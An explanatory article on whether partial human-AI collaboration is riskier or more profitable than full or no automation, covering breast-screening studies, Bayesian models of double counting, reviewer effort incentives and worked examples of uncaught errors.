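# Is Imperfect Human-AI Collaboration Riskier or More Profitable than Full Automation or None?

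## People alone, people with AI, and AI alone

In partial automation, people and an AI system share a task. Either each does part of the work, or the AI does all of it under a person's supervision. Many tasks go through an interim phase like this after people have done them alone and before AI does them alone, if it ever does. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar call this the cyborg period, which falls between the human period and the AI period. The sharing is usually imperfect. People overlook the AI's mistakes or overrule it when it is right, and checking its work takes up some of the time it saves. Whether the interim phase is riskier than the periods before and after it is a separate question from whether it is more profitable, and the answers can differ for the same task.

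With no automation, people do the whole task without AI. For example, in standard European breast cancer screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). A hospital that replaces one of the radiologists with an AI system has moved to partial automation. With full automation, AI does the whole task and no person checks or completes individual cases.

Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm and colleagues compared radiologists alone, radiologists with AI, and AI alone on the same women. Their study, ScreenTrustCAD, covered 55,581 women screened at one Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported. Two radiologists and an AI system read the images, and the researchers counted the cancers that each combination of readers found. Two radiologists found 250, one radiologist plus AI found 261, and AI alone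 found 246. All three readers together found 269, which is every cancer in the count, because the count excludes any cancer that all three missed.

In Stockholm, "AI alone" meant that the AI was the only initial reader. People still did the work that leads from a flagged image to a diagnosis. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence does not yet support replacing radiologists with autonomous AI.

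### Levels of automation

Partial automation can divide the work in very different ways. In mammography, for example, AI can take the place of a second reader. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Lund University, the AI instead gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious spots for them.

Engineers have long used scales to describe how work is divided between people and computers. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set out ten levels in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts by itself. In between, the computer may list options, recommend one, act once the person approves, or act first and report afterwards. Economists mostly treated a task as either automated or not. *Economics of Human and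 AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats automation as a continuum and sorts the outcomes into no, partial and full automation.

The best-known scale today is the one for driving, from the engineering standards body SAE International. It has six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | No automation |
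| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road | Partial |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout | Partial |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request | Partial |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and reaches a safe stop unaided | Need not take over | Full, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Travels | Full |

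The levels describe how work is divided between the person and the system. They do not rate safety or imply that risk falls steadily from one level to the next. Level 3 is the clearest reason to doubt that it does, because the person has little to do until the system needs help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983.

### Two meanings of "riskier than full automation"

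The claim that partial automation is riskier than full automation can mean that a human-AI team does worse than the same AI would do alone, or that the team does worse now than a more capable AI will do alone later. People easily confuse these meanings, but a team can do better than the AI it currently uses and still do worse than a later AI working alone.

In Stockholm, a radiologist working with the AI of the day found 261 cancers, while the AI alone found 246. The team could not have found fewer than the AI, because a flag from either reader was enough, so the radiologist could add cancers to the AI's list but not remove any. The informative result is therefore the size of the gain, which was 15 cancers among 55,581 women, or about one for every 3,700 mammograms the radiologist read.

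Suppose a later AI, reading alone, found 265 of the same 269 cancers. The number is invented, and nobody has run that comparison. In that case, the Stockholm team would have beaten the AI of its own time and lost to the later one, and the two results would not contradict each other.

The two comparisons also matter for different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to remove the radiologist this year can choose only among the systems it can buy this year. The later AI matters to someone deciding whether to wait, how fast to move through the interim phase, or how much to spend on making that phase safer. Even if the later AI did better alone, that would not show that removing the radiologist had helped. The increase from 261 to 265 reflects both a better AI and the loss of a human reader, and the better AI might have found 267 with a radiologist.

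Results also depend on who makes the final decision. In Britain, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replayed old mammograms from 45,602 women through a team of one human reader and a Google AI system. Where the screening centre's rules called for it, two human readers then arbitrated and could overrule the AI. The team caught 49.2% of the cancers that came to light within 39 months and wrongly recalled 3.2% of the healthy women. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same version of the AI alone on mammograms from 115,973 women. It caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women. The comparison is rough because the two groups of women were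 not identical, but this team missed more cancers than the AI alone and raised fewer false alarms, the opposite of the pattern in Stockholm. Which arrangement is riskier depends on how one weighs missed cancers against false alarms.

### Error rate, expected loss, profit and total risk

The simplest measure is the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong, but it depends on what counts as an error. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and took the pooled opinion of five specialists as the right answer. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used their data on 15 possible findings and calculated an error rate of 9.91% without AI and 9.39% with it. For the same experiment, Agarwal and colleagues concentrated on two broad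 findings and asked whether the radiologist's recommendation to treat or follow up was correct. It was correct in 73.2% of cases, which makes the error rate about 27%.

An error rate also prices every mistake alike. Expected loss does not: it is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over the harms. For a screening decision with two ways to go wrong, that gives

expected loss = (chance of a miss × cost of a miss) + (chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm).

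*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) compares people alone, people with AI and AI alone by expected loss. The British arbitration figures show that this loss can rise even when the error rate falls. If a flag from either the human reader or the AI had been enough for a recall, the pair would have caught 65.4% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 11.8% of the healthy women. Arbitration reduced these rates to 49.2% and 3.2%. That meant roughly 3,860 fewer false alarms and 117 more missed cancers, and the overall error rate fell from about 12% to 4%. But arbitration increased the expected loss for anyone who considers a missed cancer more than 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

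That arithmetic probably overstates the harm. Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, but 80 of those cancers were found only later, between screenings or at the next round. For 36 of the 84 women whose tumour had a known location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so recalling them might not have led to the tumour.

Profit is what an arrangement earns for whoever runs it, minus what it costs them. Li and colleagues model a firm that weighs the price of a more accurate AI against the wages it would save, and picks the cheapest mix. In the British study, the AI saved readers' time. Human readings fell by half for the women whose images the AI could process, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Total reading time still fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

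The screening service keeps that saving, while a woman whose cancer the arbitrators miss bears most of the loss. An arrangement can therefore be both profitable and risky. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic saves $8 a scan by sharing the work with AI, and that the sharing adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harm worth $200,000. The added expected loss is $20 a scan. If the law and the clinic's insurers make it pay a quarter of that, or $5, the clinic still gains $3 a scan, but the clinic and its patients together lose $12. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on others an externality. Evidence that firms gain from partial automation is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, unless the firms also pay for the harm.

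All of these measures are per case. The total risk over the whole phase is the expected loss per case multiplied by the number of cases, added up over every year the phase lasts. More cases or a longer phase can outweigh a small advantage per case, and they matter even more for a disaster that can happen only once. A 1% yearly chance over five years comes to about 4.9%, and a 0.2% yearly chance over forty years comes to about 7.7%, so an arrangement that is five times safer in any given year can be more dangerous overall. (These figures are also invented.) The risk added by the phase itself is the total minus the risk that people alone, or AI alone, would have run over the same years. The phase may also never end, since Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, rather than just a stage on the way to full automation.

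### How a team succeeds or fails

A team shows complementarity when it does better than both the people alone and the AI alone on a particular measure, so a claim of complementarity is incomplete unless it names the measure. The Stockholm team found more cancers than either the radiologists or the AI alone. But it could not have raised fewer false alarms than the AI alone, because every woman the AI flagged also counted as flagged by the team. The AI alone would have raised 768 false alarms per 100,000 women, compared with 1,382 for the two radiologists.

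Impairment means that people do worse with AI than without it. Average results can conceal it. In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's help did not improve radiologists' average performance, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Radiologists did better with the AI's predictions when these showed high confidence that a disease was absent, but worse when the predictions were uncertain, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

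One well-known cause of impairment is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might see a suspicious shadow but clear the image because the AI did. The result is an uncaught error, an AI mistake that the human supervisor fails to notice or correct. Agarwal and colleagues use a narrower, numerical definition, under which people show automation bias if they give the AI's information more weight than their own. The radiologists they studied did the opposite and gave the AI's information too little weight. People who work with AI can therefore trust it too little as well as too much, and both reduce accuracy.

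The remedy for both faults is verification, which means checking whether the AI's output is what was wanted. Some outputs take more work to check than others. When an AI marks a spot on a mammogram, the checker knows where to look, but checking a report that a mammogram is clear means reading the whole image again, so the AI saves no work.

### What models, experiments, records and forecasts can show

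Models can establish that a team will beat AI alone if people weigh advice in a certain way or if accuracy costs a certain amount, but evidence is needed to show whether those conditions hold. Models can also be used to study what no trial could. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* follows 10,000 hypothetical women for 50 years under double reading, an "AI companion" and a standalone AI, though its results can be no better than its input figures.

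Experiments compare arrangements directly, but only the ones that researchers include. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with no difference in false alarms, according to the clinical reference service epocrates. That is good evidence that radiologists with AI do better than radiologists alone. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so we can't tell from it whether the radiologists improved on what AI would have done without them.

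Field records cover systems in ordinary use, including the habits people form around them. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient deaths did not change. The drop could mean that radiologists had learned how good the AI was or that they had stopped checking it, and the rate of agreement alone is not enough to tell which. Live use also reveals faults that don't show up in old data. When Kelly and colleagues ran their AI on new patients, without letting it affect care, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 6.5% in the archive, and they had to reset its threshold.

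The total risk depends on how long the interim phase lasts. Forecasts address this question, which trials and past records cannot settle, but they have to predict more than the AI's accuracy. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. The AI in the chest X-ray experiment dates from 2019 and outperformed most of the radiologists who took part, but radiologists still read the scans.

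## Models of decisions made with AI advice

How well a person decides with an AI's advice depends on how accurate the AI is, how much information it has that the person lacks, and how the person uses the advice. Amin and colleagues model these factors together to work out when people alone, AI alone or people with AI will decide best. Their main result is that if people make one particular mistake and never learn to avoid it, an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with a person.

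### What advice is worth

In the model, a person must make a decision about something uncertain, such as whether a patient has a disease. The value of a signal (any piece of information) is the amount by which it lowers expected loss when someone uses it as well as possible. The marginal value of the AI's advice is the further reduction it brings to someone who already has information of their own:

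marginal value of the AI = value of both signals together − value of the person's signal.

The value an AI adds to a human's decision can be far smaller than the value of the AI alone. An AI that relies on the same features of an X-ray as the radiologist may be very accurate and still add almost nothing. The added value can also be far larger. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. After a flag from one of them, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. In that case, either signal alone is nearly worthless because it never changes the treatment, but the two together are valuable because flags from both raise the chance to 83%.

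People rarely use advice as well as possible, so the model subtracts a penalty:

improvement from AI advice = marginal value of the AI − penalty for using it badly.

The penalty measures how far the person's decision falls, on average, from the best decision that the same information allows. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the result is impairment. Someone who reasons perfectly has no penalty, so advice can't make their decisions worse, and the AI alone can't outperform them once they have its advice. If the team does worse than either the person or the AI alone, the cause must therefore be a mistake in how the person uses the AI.

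### Overlap and double counting

Amin and colleagues model the evidence as a large pool of small, independent cues. The person and the AI each have some of these cues and average their own to form an estimate. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI has 50 cues and the person has 10 of those, λ is 0.2.

The person in the model makes one mistake, correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. If a doctor and an AI read the same blood test and agree, for example, the doctor takes the agreement as confirmation and counts the test twice. The person knows how accurate they and the AI are, and weights each estimate by its precision (1 divided by the variance of its error). Those weights would be ideal if the evidence did not overlap.

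Write *h* for the person's precision, *a* for the AI's, *p* for the precision of what anyone would have believed beforehand (the prior), and *T* for the sum of the three. The expected loss, measured as squared error, is 1/(*p* + *h*) for the person alone and 1/(*p* + *a*) for the AI alone. For the team it is

1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*².

The first term is the loss the team would have if the evidence really were independent. The second is the cost of the overlap.

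As a hypothetical example, suppose nobody has any idea of the answer beforehand, so the prior is flat and *p* is zero. The person has seen ten cues, and their error has a variance of 1.

| What the AI has seen | Overlap | Person alone | AI alone | Team that double counts | Team with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cues, all among the person's 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 10 cues, 2 of them among the person's | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
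| 40 cues, including all of the person's | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the AI's estimate is the person's estimate plus noise, so its error has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the person's error. Precision weighting gives two-thirds of the weight to the person and one-third to the AI. The variance of the combined estimate is then (4/9 × 1) + (1/9 × 2) + (2 × 2/9 × 1), or 1.11, which is higher than the person's own variance of 1, so the person would have done better to ignore the AI.

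In the second row, the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a covariance of only 0.2, so averaging them cancels much of the error and the variance falls to 0.60. Double counting doesn't reduce accuracy here, because equal weights are right for two equally good estimates, but it will make the person too confident in the result.

In the third row, the person's estimate is a noisy copy of the AI's. The person still gives their own estimate a fifth of the weight, which raises the variance from the AI's 0.25 to 0.28. This team is far better than the person alone and slightly worse than the AI alone.

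The formula implies that these penalties are modest whatever the precisions and overlap. Double counting makes the team's loss at most an eighth larger than the loss of its better member working alone, while sharing the decision can cut the better member's loss by up to half. So if a team does dramatically worse than one of its members, double counting can't be the main reason in this model. The person must be making some other mistake, such as misjudging how accurate the AI is.

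### Three patterns as AI improves

If overlap stays fixed while the AI's precision rises, the formula yields two thresholds. When λ is above one half, the AI's advice makes the person worse until *a* reaches (2λ − 1)(*p* + *h*). When λ is below one half, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it knows is new to the person. The AI alone beats the team once *a* exceeds the automation threshold:

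[*h* − 2λ*p* + √((*h* − 2λ*p*)² + 8λ*h*(*p* + *h*))] / 4λ.

More overlap raises the first threshold and lowers the second, so the range in which the team does best shrinks from both ends. It vanishes when λ reaches ½ + *h*/(2(*p* + *h*)). Amin and colleagues draw one example of each pattern, with *p* and *h* both equal to 1. Their formulas then give these ranges for the AI's precision:

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Team does best | AI alone does best |
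|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | Up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With low overlap, collaboration produces complementarity from the start, and automation comes later. With intermediate overlap, the interim phase begins with impairment, so an organisation would do better to withhold the AI until it improves. With high overlap, sharing the work is never best, and the best arrangement switches directly from people alone to AI alone as soon as the AI is more accurate than they are.

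The high-overlap pattern is the least robust. It depends on the prior, and with a flat prior it appears only when the person already has all of the AI's cues. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to yes-or-no decisions in which both answers are equally likely beforehand, and there too the jump requires complete overlap.

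The thresholds compare a team with the same AI working alone. A later AI beats today's team at a lower precision than that. For example, the team in the second row of the illustration has a variance of 0.60. If the AI's precision doubles while the overlap stays at 0.2, the new AI alone has a variance of 0.50 and beats the old team. But the person and the new AI together would have a variance of 0.42, so removing the person would still be a mistake. With this overlap, a later AI beats the old team once its precision passes 1.67, but it does better without the person only above 3.27.

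### Whether people double count

The evidence for correlation neglect comes mainly from experiments without AI. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants in Bonn, mostly students, to guess how many items an imaginary container held. One group saw four independent estimates from computers, which in one round were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The other group saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three (10.5, 11 and 6). Both groups had the same information, and the best guess for either was 7.75. Averaging the second set without correcting for the repeated 12 gives 9.88. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

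Tripling the payment for accuracy did not reduce the bias. In related market experiments, participants improved little, if at all, even though they learned the right answer and their profits after every round. But when participants had only two messages to combine instead of four, Enke and Zimmermann's estimate of the typical participant's bias fell from 0.68 to zero, on a scale where 1 means complete double counting. Drawing people's attention to the overlap also reduced the bias.

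A person with one AI adviser has only two opinions to combine, so the bias may be mild. But the participants in Bonn knew exactly how their messages overlapped, while a doctor seldom knows what an AI's opinion is based on. Some evidence from radiology suggests that the bias also affects decisions made with AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, notes that Agarwal and colleagues compared 12 models of how their radiologists used the AI's predictions. In the model that performed best, the radiologists ignored the dependence between the AI's information and their own.

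Kong and colleagues tested their version on people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person gave an answer, saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b (both AI models from 2024), and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how much partial neglect there was. The evidence on trust was much clearer. People gave the AI only about 29% of the weight it deserved.

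In the yes-or-no version of the model, people who undertrust the AI this much suffer impairment only if overlap exceeds 0.86. The highest overlap that Kong and colleagues estimated was about 0.20, in mathematics, so double counting was far too weak to make the AI harmful. Undertrust did lower accuracy with the stronger model, GPT-4o. People using it got 85.1% right, while GPT-4o alone got 88.4%. In a simulation, a rule that relied on the AI more sensibly raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule did worse than the real people, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule couldn't use.

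### What changes if people learn

If people discover the overlap and correct for it, the team's variances in the illustration become 1.00, 0.60 and 0.25. Impairment disappears, and the AI alone is never more accurate than the team. The claim that automation is inevitable therefore depends on people not learning to make this correction, as Amin and colleagues stress. With perfect learners, the argument for full automation is about cost. In the third case, for example, a perfect learner gives their own estimate no weight, so keeping the person adds a salary but no accuracy.

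Someone who learns to trust the AI more, but not to allow for overlap, will double count shared information more heavily. Kong and colleagues calculate that a person who neglects overlap and gives the AI half its proper weight avoids impairment until overlap passes 0.75. At full weight, the threshold falls to 0.5. Greater trust does help when the AI is strong. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone overtakes a person who gives its advice half weight when it is 1.41 times as capable as they are, and one who gives it full weight when it is 1.62 times as capable. Whether to train people to trust AI more therefore depends on the job.

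It is also unclear how much people can learn about AI from ordinary work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that misjudgements of AI persist because its performance varies from task to task and new models arrive before people have learned how well the old ones perform. Feedback is also selective, since a manager who rejects an AI's recommendation to hire someone never sees how that person would have done. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds a related problem into a simulation, where people learn how good an AI is only when they verify its output, and unverified use leads them to overestimate it.

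The outcome depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast the AI improves. The model assumes that people don't learn, which is surely too pessimistic for a radiologist who uses the same system for years and gets biopsy results back. The assumption may be about right for an office worker whose AI changes every few months.

### Whether overlap stays fixed

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends on the field of work and hardly at all on how good the AI is. If an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the person already has stays constant. They accept that this fails when the pool changes, for instance because the AI gains a new sensor or the person starts attending to different things. It may also fail between two AI models from about the same period. From the quiz data, Kong and colleagues estimated an overlap of 0.13 for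 Llama and 0.07 for GPT-4o, the more capable model. Overlap varied more between quiz subjects, from 0.20 in mathematics to roughly zero in moral reasoning.

The pool also matters because an AI that can reach only part of the evidence may never reach the automation threshold, even though that threshold is finite whenever there is any overlap. Suppose that 100 equally informative cues bear on a case and that an AI can reach 50 of them. A doctor has 30, of which 10 are within the AI's reach and 20 come from examining the patient. The overlap is 0.2, and with a flat prior the AI would need about 98 cues to do better without the doctor, but it can reach only 50. The doctor therefore improves on even the best AI without access to the patient, despite double counting and never learning. Automation can be called "inevitable" only if AI will eventually have access to nearly everything that people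 see.

Designers can also change the overlap. Amin and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict what people miss, which would make it a better adviser even if its accuracy stayed the same.

### When a better AI means less effort

The models so far assume that the person wants exactly what the organisation wants and spares no effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) drops both assumptions. In its model, a firm must choose among projects without knowing which is which. One is best for the firm, one is the worker's favourite, and one is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The AI identifies the projects with probability *E*. The worker does so with probability *e*, which depends on how hard they try, and they dislike effort.

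In Athey and colleagues' model, if the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI fails, so a better AI gives the worker less reason to try. If the worker has the final say, they have more reason to try, because effort lets them choose the option they prefer. That incentive still weakens as the AI improves, since they can fall back on its suggestion. They conclude that a firm may want to leave a person in charge even when the AI would choose better, solely to maintain the person's effort. Experimenters have since looked for the same loss of effort among recruiters.

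In their simplest worked case, with the AI in charge, the worker's effort is 1 − *E*. If the firm's best project is worth 1 to it and the worker's favourite is worth α, the firm expects

*E* + α(1 − *E*)².

With α at 0.8, the firm earns 0.80 without any AI and 0.70 with an AI that succeeds half the time. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time for the firm to earn as much as it would without it. Between those two success rates, the firm pays for technology that leaves it worse off, because the worker cuts back by more than the AI contributes.

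The worked case favors that conclusion because it assumes that, without AI, the worker tries hard enough to always find the answer. If the worker cares half as much about the outcome, the same AI raises the firm's earnings from 0.40 to 0.60. With these effort costs, a weak AI hurts the firm only if workers already do the job well without it, earning the firm more than half of what its best project is worth.

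A firm in the danger zone might deliberately keep an AI unreliable so that workers stay alert, or choose one whose suggestions the workers dislike. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) illustrates the second option with hiring. A manager who prefers applicants like themselves has little reason to work hard if the AI shares that preference. An unbiased AI might provoke the manager into reading every application, but only to make a case for the applicant they already wanted, so the firm may not benefit from the extra effort.

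Effort can fall even when the worker has no favourite. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who gains from a right answer, loses from a wrong one, and finds it tiring to work out the answer. Such a person defers whenever

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − (cost of effort ÷ (reward + penalty)).

If the reward and the penalty are both 1 and effort reduces the payoff by 0.2, it is rational to accept advice from an AI that is ten percentage points less accurate than oneself. Decisions then become less accurate even though the person reasons correctly, so learning about the AI won't solve the problem. Paying for accuracy only partly helps. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that, if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people trying grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

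Qi and Wang model both effort and misjudgement. Their worker divides limited time among projects, each of which takes some time to set up and then as much checking as the worker chooses. If the worker judges the AI's accuracy correctly, a better AI always raises total output, because the time saved on checking goes into more projects, but if the worker overrates the AI, a better one can lower output. For example, if setting up a project takes one unit of time, a worker without AI successfully completes 0.32 projects per unit of time. With an AI that gets 18% of projects right, but which the worker believes gets 33% right, output rises to 0.34. With a better AI that gets 29% right, but which the worker believes gets 50% right, the worker stops checking altogether and output falls to 0.29, below the level without AI. If the worker had judged the better AI correctly, output would have been 0.38.

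### Cases that go wrong together

All these models score an arrangement by its average result. That is enough if the cases are independent and the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of misjudging each of 1,000 patients. If the errors are independent, about ten patients suffer, and rarely more than twenty. If the errors all stem from one hidden fault that has a 1% chance of existing, there is a 99% chance that nobody suffers and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten patients either way, so the models score the two situations equally, even for a hospital that could cope with twenty errors but not with 1,000.

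Keeping people involved may help with such shared faults, because different people make different mistakes. But if the same AI advises all of them and they have stopped checking its advice, they will make the same mistakes too.

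## Models of accident risk under partial automation

People supervising an AI can reduce its errors at every stage of its development and still let more through as it improves, if their vigilance falls faster than its error rate. The table below uses invented figures to show how risk could rise and then fall during an interim phase in which an AI does the work and people check it. Each stage has 10,000 cases, in which people working alone would make 100 errors.

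| Stage | Errors the AI makes | Share people catch | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| Middle | 400 | 70% | 120 |
| Late | 50 | 20% | 40 |

At the middle stage, the team makes more errors than people alone, even though the AI makes far fewer than it used to. The team also makes more errors than the late AI would make alone, which is 50. But removing the supervisors at the middle stage would raise errors from 120 to 400. An organisation in that position would do better to stop using the AI, or to catch more than 75% of its errors, than to automate fully.

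Uncaught errors are a product:

uncaught errors = number of cases × AI's error rate × share of its errors that people miss.

If the number of cases stays the same, uncaught errors rise whenever the share of errors missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Between the early and middle stages, the error rate falls by a factor of 2.5 while the share missed grows sixfold, from 5% to 30%, so uncaught errors grow by a factor of 2.4. Between the middle and late stages, the error rate falls by a factor of eight while the share missed grows by a factor of only 2.7, so uncaught errors fall by two-thirds.

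The rise must eventually end, because people can't miss more than 100% of the errors. It can be largest where supervision was initially excellent. If people miss half of the errors at first, the share missed can at most double, but if they miss 5%, it can grow twentyfold. Because of the same limit, once the AI alone would make fewer than 100 errors, the team must also make fewer than 100. In this example, partial automation can therefore be riskier than no automation only while full automation with the same AI would be at least as risky.

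That conclusion depends on supervisors never making things worse. Real supervisors sometimes overrule an AI that is right, and the team does worse than the AI alone if they introduce more errors than they fix. As the AI improves, it takes fewer introduced errors for this to happen. At the middle stage, supervisors fix 280 errors, so they would have to spoil more than 280 of the 9,600 cases the AI got right, or about 3%. At the late stage, they fix only ten, so spoiling 11 of the 9,950 cases the AI got right is enough.

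The example also counts all errors equally. If an uncaught AI error does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a human error, the 40 errors of the late stage do more total harm than the 100 that people would make alone.

### Why people might miss a larger share

One reason is that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, as noted in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences. Experiments with automated systems have found a similar loss of vigilance. Another reason is that checking brings less reward when there are fewer errors to find. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, which showed how expensive it becomes to keep people trying, also has the elements needed to produce a rise and then a fall in uncaught errors.

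In the model of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes an effort *e* finds a share of the errors that depends on *e*. Take the simplest version, in which the share found equals *e*, the effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2, and each correct result earns them a reward *R*. The reviewer then does best by choosing *e* = *Rp*, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of an uncaught error is

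*p*(1 − *Rp*).

With *R* at 10, the reviewer makes full effort when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and catches every error. When the AI's error rate falls to 5%, the reviewer catches only half of the errors, so 250 of every 10,000 results are wrong. At 1%, the reviewer catches a tenth of the errors, and 90 of every 10,000 results are wrong. Uncaught errors peak when the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors. Doubling the reward halves this peak and delays it until the AI's error rate falls to 2.5%.

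The paper's remedy is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for finding them. Their effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors and how large the bonus is, rather than on how good the AI is. If reviewers keep catching the same share of errors, uncaught errors fall in proportion to the AI's error rate and the peak disappears. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to look only for the planted ones.

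Employers may respond to the cost of vigilance in other ways. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that a rational firm may delay adopting advanced AI, choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, or rely on AI entirely and accept occasional failures. The last option would double the number of errors at the peak in the example above, from 250 to 500.

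Failures can rise even when nobody is lazy or mistaken. In Qi and Wang's model, a better AI raises the output of a worker who judges it correctly, but the share of projects that fail also rises until the worker stops checking. If setting up a project again takes one unit of time, the results are:

| Projects the AI gets right unaided | Projects that fail after checking | Successes per unit of time | Failures per unit of time |
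|---|---|---|---|
| None (people alone) | 32% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 29% | 38% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The worker in Qi and Wang's model earns nothing from a failed project and loses only the time spent on it, so the right choice is to start more projects and check each one less. That may be reasonable for drafts of advertising copy. But if a failed project can injure someone, the same behaviour more than triples the harm per hour by the third row, while a manager who counts only successes sees steady improvement.

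*Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which extra cases outweigh a lower error rate. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. In the opening example, tripling the number of cases at the late stage would produce 120 uncaught errors, more than people made working alone on the original 10,000 cases. Whether this outcome is worse overall depends on what would have happened to the extra 20,000 cases without AI. It may be better if they are patients who would otherwise have gone untreated.

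### Failure, harm and severity

The uncaught-error example follows an AI that improves over time. Instead, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, ask what happens when an organisation loosens its supervision of an AI that stays the same. They write the expected loss per decision as

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that a failure leads to harm × average severity of the harm.

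The chance of a failure depends on the AI's quality, while the chance that a failure leads to harm depends on the level of automation, which ranges from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Sah show that, if every failed output that takes effect does harm, the second probability is the chance that nothing stops a failed output before it takes effect. An organisation can measure this from how quickly it detects failures and whether staff can override the system.

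Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month, with figures chosen for illustration. The system fails in 3% of cases, and each failure that gets through costs $50,000. With little supervision, 85% of failures get through, for an expected loss of $1.275 million a month. Human review cuts the share that gets through to 15% and the expected loss to $225,000. Review is worth paying for if it costs less than the difference, $1.05 million a month.

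To find the best level of automation, they add up the costs:

total cost = cost of automation + cost of oversight + expected loss.

Srivastava and Sah assume that more automation makes harm more likely. With the failure rate and the severity fixed, expected loss therefore rises with the level of automation, so partial automation is always riskier than the lowest level and less risky than the highest. It may well be the cheapest arrangement, however. Total cost is lowest at the level where a little more automation would save exactly as much in running costs as it would add in expected losses. That level is lower when harms are more severe or failures more frequent.

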